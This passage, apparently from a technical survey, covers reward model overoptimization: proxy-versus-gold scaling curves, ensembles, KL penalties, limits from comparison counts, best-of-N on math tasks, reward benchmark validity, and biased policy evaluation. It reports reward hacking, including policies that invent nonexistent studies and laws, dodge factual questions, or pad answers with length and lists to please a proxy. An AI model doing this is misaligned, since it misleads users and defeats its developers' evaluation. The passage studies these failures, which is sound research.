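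The fitted best-of-N curve declines fairly gently. If the gold score peaks at N = 100, it still has about 74% of its peak gain at N = 10,000. In the earlier example with rare bad responses, the true reward also peaked near N = 100 but was below its starting value by N = 10,000. The proxies' errors were therefore probably less concentrated than in that example.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the decline in gold score. If gold scores are also normal, a positive share of any increase in the proxy score is real on average, and this share is the shrinkage factor from the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. The proxy then exaggerates the improvement, but the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the fall to come mainly from systematic error on responses unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers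 are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They attribute most of β to such errors, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise. This is their interpretation of the fitted constants, since the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that when an imperfect proxy is optimized, the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as well as rise and then fall. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that the search favors.

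### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as they grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More data also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

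Policy size made little difference to overoptimization, though only two sizes were tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this result with a finding for direct alignment methods, where a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

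Gao and colleagues also suggested that proxies that predict held-out comparisons equally well might withstand optimization equally well, and found weak evidence for this. In a more revealing test, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) trained one proxy from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model, both 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons, and optimized two policies against each. They measured the share of the increase in proxy score that the gold score did not match.

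| Policy | Qwen proxy | Llama proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 41% | 43% |
| Llama | 61% | 66% |

The amount of overoptimization was similar for the two proxies, but the policies behaved differently. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30% of tests, but usually avoided answering factual questions. Held-out accuracy may therefore help predict how much a policy will exploit a proxy, but not what behavior will result.

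### KL penalties and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, adding one improved the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget that works for one method is a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

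Wang and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, and the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. By the end of training it had fallen by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute this to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can move. In single runs with other penalties, the gold score fell by 0.067 with a weak one and by at most 0.007 with two stronger ones. This fits Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping. But the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had leveled off, so nearly all of its later increase came without a matching gain in the gold score.

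Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × ( α − β ln(d/k) ) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The extra term βd ln k grows with the number of rounds, but the method does not address the part of the error attributed to noise.

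Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a gold model of seven billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design, and most methods gained less after the third. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. This remedy follows from the coverage theorems, since each round adds data about behavior the policy has just adopted.

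### Errors in the gold model and behind the averages

A gold model is also a learned evaluator, so these experiments leave out any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In the conference version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that the design gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates overoptimization more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model.

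The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scores the pothole higher, so moving from N = 10 to N = 30,000 counts as an improvement in this experiment.

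Gold models can also be unreliable on the responses that matter most, those of an optimized policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained its gold model on votes for Reddit stories, and notes that agreement with those votes does not establish that the model judges such responses reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic rewards. It added a test judged by GPT-4o, which is also a model standing in for people.

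Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve with a single peak, but on the riddle it rose, fell and rose again. Wang and colleagues found a more serious case of an average hiding a problem. When they trained a Llama policy against the Llama proxy, the average gold score on ordinary prompts rose, while the share of separate factual questions that the policy answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

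Even with a perfect gold model, such a curve would not give a uniform guarantee, because it describes only the policies that one optimizer passed through. Other policies at the same KL divergence may be much worse. Gao and colleagues warn that a small but well-targeted change could greatly alter a policy's behavior while keeping the KL divergence small.

### Ensembles of reward models

Instead of relying on one proxy, developers can train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on identical data. The proxies differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of their final layer. The study compared three ways to combine the scores:

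- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five scores

The second and third methods are forms of pessimism, although neither gives a proven lower bound on the true reward.

The gold model had seven billion parameters, and the main proxies had 44 million. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Neither pessimistic method showed overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single proxies with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

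In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single proxy and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using real preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same language model with ensembles whose members came from different ones. For evaluation, they used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data.

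On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The preference data did not determine how the models should score unusual responses, so those scores depended on chance differences in training.

Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-N on a summarization task, the selected summaries beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pretraining and 90% with ensembles that did not. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models, and with separately pretrained ensembles it happened only for the smallest reward models.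 PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's scores did, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxies can miss their errors.

Some failures affected every member of an ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. An optimized policy can move into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

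Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this means for averages. Suppose J evaluators have errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ],

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance among the evaluators' scores for one response. With five evaluators and ρ = 0.5, these are 0.6σ² and 0.4σ². Adding evaluators can never bring the variance of the average error below 0.5σ². As ρ approaches 1, the disagreement vanishes and averaging brings no benefit.

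Estimating the shared error requires evidence about quality beyond the scores, because the scores would be unchanged if a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount. A noisy gold model makes the estimate harder, because its independent errors look exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four evaluators reduced the variance of the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. In another, five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average of all five exaggerated quality less than single evaluators did and chose correct answers slightly more often. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly chose better than the plain average. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the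 problems, so this test is limited evidence.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to reduce the computation that ensembles need by sharing most of one network or averaging the parameters of several models. Reducing computation does not in itself make the errors more independent.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean scaling law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and derives it from a simple model.

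There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normal with mean μ and variance σ². A prompt makes each response in the pool suitable with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The original policy picks among suitable responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. For any policy that uses the comparisons and whose average KL divergence from the original is at most K,

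gain in gold reward ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses the KL budget. The reward is normal under the original policy, so the inequality behind the Russo–Zou bound limits the gain to σ√(2K).

The second bound uses the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, which are worth μ on average. A policy can therefore gain no more, on average, than Z, the amount by which the best suitable response in the comparisons exceeds μ, or zero if none does. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. Replacing the maximum by a sum gives, for every t > 0,

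e^(t × E[Z]) ≤ E[ e^(tZ) ] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives a gain of at most σ√( 2 ln(1 + 2pM) ).

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which requires at most M comparisons and reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the best one. For large K and M, its gain approaches at least σ√( 2 min{ K, ln(p√(2M)) } ). For a fixed p, this expression and the upper limit eventually differ by at most a factor of √2. The same upper limit holds when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy can still come within a constant factor that depends on the noise.

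The table gives the results for p = 0.1.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain | Largest useful K, upper limit | Largest useful K, construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.26σ | 5.3 nats | 1.5 nats |
| 10,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 nats | 2.6 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | 3.8 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.94σ | 12.2 nats | 5.0 nats |

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget would waste information and a larger one would risk overoptimization.

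The theorem limits the gain in gold reward but does not predict a fall. In the construction, the proxy score is the average gold reward given the comparisons. Selecting for a high score does not bias this average, so a larger budget can never hurt. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy with worse errors than this ideal one.

The model also assumes that knowing the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another, as does Marklund and colleagues' theorem on catastrophe. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and here p has to represent all of that generalization.

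### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score for any N up to 8,192. They also tested exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

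For each setting, they fitted a + b f(M) to the peak gains of ten proxies, using four choices of f. The table shows the share of the variation that each curve explains in four of the settings. In the noisy settings, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
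| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, exact, tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M. With exact labels, the predicted √(ln M) curve fit significantly better for the two larger proxies, but the two curves fit about equally well for the smallest. The curves are hard to tell apart because, between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √(ln M) departs from a straight line in ln M by only about 4% of its range.

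The fit is impressive given how far the experiment departs from the theory. The test prompts were new, so all the gain came from generalization, and the gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed. The peak gains may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best N on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning or human preferences.

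The evidence for the advice on KL budgets is more indirect, because the fitted curves describe the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The theory also leaves a wide range for the largest useful budget. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, that budget is between 3.8 and 9.9 nats, which for best-of-N means an N between about 120 and 54,000.

The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that a developer has already tested. Once M is large, ten times as many comparisons raise the two estimates of the largest useful budget by 1.15 and 2.3 nats. A developer who has found the best N for one dataset could therefore expect it to grow by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 with ten times as many comparisons, but would still need to measure true reward to find the initial N.

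## Experiments on tasks whose answers can be checked

In experiments with a gold model, the model's mistakes count as true value. Questions with known answers avoid this problem because the experimenter can compare each final answer with the correct one. The true reward is then 1 or 0, and J(π) is the policy's accuracy.

### Best-of-N on school and college questions

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N and their pessimistic alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, on about 1,000 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry from MMLU. Open language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, and four reward models, ranging from 1.4 billion parameters (OASST) to about 8 billion (ArmoRM), scored them. The researchers generated about 20,000 answers to each question, then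 repeatedly drew random subsets to see which answer each method would return.

With OASST, best-of-N first raised accuracy on GSM8K and then lowered it, while the reward model's score kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to a single random answer. (Going from 50% correct to 55% counts as a 10% gain.)

| Language model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
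|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

When the OASST reward model scored 8,192 answers, the highest-scoring one was correct less often than an answer picked at random. If the model's errors had nothing to do with whether an answer was correct, its highest-scoring answer would be correct at least as often as a random one. OASST must therefore give its highest scores disproportionately to wrong answers, which is a systematic error rather than a random one.

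With ArmoRM as the reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy for every language model tested and beat the pessimistic method, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. In some settings, accuracy never declined as N grew. Huang and colleagues think this happens when the answers resemble the reward model's training data.

The accuracy of the pessimistic method hardly ever declined with N, as the theory predicts. But the comparison in the table favors this method, because it uses the best β for each case but a single fixed N for best-of-N. When the researchers also tuned N, the two methods did about equally well, so on these tasks pessimism mainly protects against choosing too large an N. They attribute the similar performance to the right-or-wrong rewards, for which their theorem allows best-of-N to be nearly optimal, and suggest that the results might differ if graders also checked the reasoning.

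### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of each unusual answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the reward model's internal features, meaning the numbers that one of its middle layers computes for an answer.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features for answers that the language model gives to GSM8K training questions.
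3. Measure the predictor's squared error α(x, y) on each new answer, and return the answer with the highest r̂(x, y) − λα(x, y).

The predictor's error tends to be small on answers like those it trained on and larger on others. Training it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Its training examples come from the language model, so they only approximate the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues call the penalized score a lower confidence bound, but they prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear setting.

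The experiments tested the method with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, OASST as the main reward model, and N up to 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions, so MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tested it on unfamiliar material. Each entry gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Method of ranking answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
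|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination gained 3.3 percentage points at the best N and 9.6 points at N = 512. Yu and colleagues also report a relative gain of 15.5%, but this compares the combination's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With N = 512 for both, the relative gain is 13.4%.

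On the two harder sets, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model's scores. All three methods return the same answer when there is only one to choose from (N = 1), so a single answer's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was probably no more than about 17%. Picking the most typical of 512 answers raised accuracy to 22%, while picking the highest-scoring one lowered it to less than 2%.

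The penalty requires two more network passes per answer, which together take about as much computation as scoring the answer with the reward model. The penalty's weight must also be chosen. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. Larger predictors reproduced the features more exactly but led to slightly worse selection, because they also became accurate on unusual answers.

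Among 1,000 answers to a word problem, OASST gave one of the highest scores to a long, wrong answer. The penalty moved that answer near the bottom of the ranking, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the answer not following the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favoring correctly formatted answers instead of detecting errors in reasoning.

### Predicting results from a fixed benchmark

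To predict how good a policy will be after optimization against a reward model, researchers usually measure the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which is the share of cases where it scores the better response higher. Like the mean squared error on reference responses, this accuracy is an average over one distribution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model to the current policy's own responses, which may differ from those in the benchmark, and therefore measures accuracy on the training prompts instead.

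How well a benchmark predicts results depends on the optimization method. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their results on these tasks was 0.87.

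Scores on the same benchmark poorly predicted the results of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality. Some of the top scorers did badly because they were built from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline from overoptimization.

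Coverage is a plausible explanation for the contrast. Best-of-16 only returns responses that the original model generated, and its KL divergence from that model is at most 1.84 nats. PPO changes the policy, so its later responses can differ much more from anything in the benchmark.

Other studies also find that benchmark accuracy predicts training results unevenly:

- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies.
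- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while CARE, the paper's own benchmark, explained more than 60%.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. Their rank correlations with PPO results were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. For best-of-N they were no better, at 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26, so the high correlation in Malik and colleagues' experiment is not a general rule.
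- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on 12 simulated control tasks, reward models with clearly different fit to the preference data led to policies of similar quality.

Policies trained against evaluators of nearly equal accuracy can also end up with opposite results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but test performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

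The judge behind the collapse was more likely than the other judge to pick the right response for an unsound reason. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of the other judge's. A policy could learn to exploit such reasons, for example by adding bullet points if the judge favors them. However, a third language model decided which reasons were sound, and comparing two judges can't establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

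### Measuring the responses that optimization selects

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured accuracy on the selected responses themselves. They used 14 reward models and 500 problems from MATH, and ran best-of-N up to N = 1,024. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence, f(x) a curve fitted to the true reward and g(x) a curve fitted to the reward model's score. Their measure of overoptimization is

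γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

with both integrals running from zero to the largest divergence tested. If g(x) = x and f(x) = x − x²/4 up to x = 2, for instance, γ is 0.5.

This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO training. It also closely matched best-of-64 results, but γ comes from best-of-N curves, so agreement on the problems used to compute it is partly expected. The PPO result and the match on a separate set of Chinese college-entrance problems are stronger evidence.

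Measuring γ requires more than 500,000 model evaluations for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that correlates with γ but needs less computation. The table shows four of the 16 designs they tried, with results for one of their two policies.

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 3% |
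| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 model | 18% |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The mathematics part of the original RewardBench uses the first design. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect responses were much longer, so a reward model could score well just by favoring short answers. A fixed benchmark can be informative if its responses are varied and the correct ones don't differ from the incorrect ones in such obvious ways. One design explained 83% of the variation in PPO accuracy, while another, which explained about 90% of the variation in γ, explained 74%, so tracking γ as closely as possible was not the best way to predict PPO results.

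An average over many prompts can also hide poor choices within each prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the response it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

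Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had better responses overall, and both GPT-5's scores and the reference scores reflected this. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Differences within prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 19% of the variance in the reference scores, so they contributed

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

of the total correlation of 0.47. Best-of-N can use only this part, because it compares responses to the same prompt.

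Adding deliberately bad responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 but did not make GPT-5 better at choosing among the similar responses. On a smaller sample, five other judges captured between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement, and all five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

When GPT-5 scored responses separately, it gave both responses in a pair the same score two-thirds of the time and captured 21% of the possible improvement. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two responses directly, it captured 61%. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses and a limited computing budget. The reference scores are imperfect, but Landesberg found the same gap between overall agreement and useful selection on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers.

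### Reward errors that speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors help a policy reach a high true reward sooner, although accuracy and mean squared error penalize every error.

The reason is policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and PPO. As in the earlier REINFORCE example, a common, mediocre response can gain weight faster than a rare, excellent one. The table shows example growth rates. In the simplest case, a response's growth rate is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The remaining 79% of the probability is spread over many bad responses with a reward of −1.

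| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Growth rate with the true reward | Growth rate if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −0.004 |

With the true reward, the mediocre response gains weight about 18 times as fast as the best one and soon takes nearly all the probability. Learning then almost stops, because the best response has become very rare and the mediocre one is hardly better than the average. The policy eventually stops being stalled, but Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts rare enough. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1, only the best response gains weight, so the policy moves straight towards it.

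They confirmed this in a simulation with the same three reward levels, exact gradients and a separate weight for each response. The policy trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled, while the policy trained on the reward with the error went directly to the best one. The difference in training time grew as they lowered the initial probability of the best response. Simulations with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

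The benefit depends on how responses are related. If the mediocre and best responses share features, training on one can also raise the probability of the other, so the policy need not get stuck on the mediocre response.

A further test used tasks in which a program could check whether each response satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under two scoring rules, one giving half credit for each constraint and the other giving credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the stricter rule let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, the model tended to learn both under either rule. In some exceptions, it learned both with half credit but failed under the stricter rule.

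The helpful errors are underestimates of mediocre responses, errors that are also harmless in Buckman and colleagues' theorem. Shang and colleagues also point out that overestimating a bad response that is common at the start can stall training, even if its inflated score stays below that of the best response.

The effect of a reward error also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-N can select a wrong answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses, if the reward model scores it highly. Policy-gradient training seldom samples such an answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect. But their guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose response features have length at most 1 and reward errors are at most 1. The guarantee then keeps the policy within one percentage point of the policy trained without reward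 errors for one unit of training time only if the affected responses have a total initial probability below about one in a million. For each further unit of time, that limit falls by a factor of about 22,000.

Shang and colleagues then tried to improve the benchmark accuracy measure by ignoring errors that are unlikely to do harm. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models and used another reward model's scores as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring these errors has therefore not yet produced a reliable way to choose a reward model.

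### Correct answers and individual questions

Tasks with checkable answers are a narrow part of what people ask language models to do, and the checks are imperfect. Shang and colleagues note that graders of mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer, and that software tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A grader that ignores the steps gives full credit to a policy that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

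Best-of-N can also raise average accuracy while greatly lowering accuracy on some questions. As N grows, it becomes more likely to return the answer the reward model scores highest, so its accuracy on each question approaches either 100% or zero. Suppose a language model answers each of 100 questions correctly 70% of the time, and the answer the reward model scores highest is correct for 80 of them. With a large enough N, average accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but accuracy on the other 20 questions falls from 70% to zero. Even a uniform guarantee for J(π) would permit this, because J(π) is an average over questions.

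## Evaluations in practice: refugee matching, leaderboards and a chatbot update

Experimenters with an answer key or a gold model can track true value throughout a search. In practice, people who search with an evaluator usually see only its estimates and need another way to decide whether to trust them.

### How researchers defend their estimates

Bastani and colleagues examined how researchers make that choice in papers published in *Management Science*, a leading journal for quantitative research on decisions. They looked for papers that fit a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported the resulting gain. A keyword search covering 2015 to 2024 returned 875 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, the team read the remaining 111 papers in full, and 55 met the criteria.

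In 53 of the 55 papers, the authors judged the optimized policy with a predictive model. In 35 of these, the same model had also chosen the policy. Only nine of the 53 papers gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of those intervals accounted for the policy search.

Many papers offered no defense of the method. Bastani and colleagues group the usual defenses into four:

- The model is accurate on average, well calibrated, and stable when refitted to different samples of the data. Accuracy was the most common argument, appearing in 25 papers.
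- The historical decisions were random.
- The model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship.
- The analyst used separate data to choose the policy and to train the model that evaluated it. Only four papers did this.

The survey covers only papers in one journal whose abstracts seemed to report a gain, so its figure of 53 out of 55 may not be typical of other fields. It measures how common the method is, but not how far the reported gains were from the true gains.

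### Two examples that pass the usual checks

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example for each source of bias that remains after sample splitting. In the first, the model's form is too simple. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst has unlimited records, with doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line through the origin.

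The fitted line has a slope of 0.995. Its mean squared error is only 0.003 because it is nearly right for 99% of doses. Since the line rises with dose, the search picks the largest dose, 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 but the true benefit is 0. Splitting the data does not change this result, because with unlimited records both halves give the same line.

In the second example, the model has the right form. An agency sends people to location A or B, and has sent nearly everyone to B. In both locations, the outcome is bx plus noise, where b is positive and x is a personal characteristic that averages zero. No assignment can improve the average outcome, because location has no effect.

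The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With so few records from A, the data hardly distinguish an effect of x that applies everywhere from one that applies only at B, and the penalty splits the effect evenly between the two. The fitted model predicts bx at B but only bx/2 at A, so A looks better for anyone with a negative x. Sending these people to A gives a predicted gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20b, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on separate records splits the effect in the same way, so it also predicts the false gain.

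Bastani and colleagues prove that in this example the model can become perfectly accurate and stable as data accumulate, while the overestimate stays above about 0.13b. In their proof, location A becomes rarer as the dataset grows. They acknowledge that with a correctly specified model the problem disappears in the limit of unlimited data, so the example shows a risk for finite datasets that contain little data on some options.

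### A simulation in which no assignment helps

Resettlement agencies assign arriving refugees to cities that each have a limited number of places. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and others proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each city and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Their study and a later one by Narges Ahani and others estimated employment gains of 22% to 75%. Several countries have since used such methods to place thousands of refugees.

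Bastani and colleagues simulated the American setting, with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics followed the published statistics. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score. Suppose two refugees have personal scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations have scores of 0.4 and 0.2. One assignment gives the refugees chances of 50% and 20%, and the other gives 40% and 30%, so the expected number employed is 0.7 either way. The same holds for any number of refugees as long as every place is taken, so any estimated gain is false.

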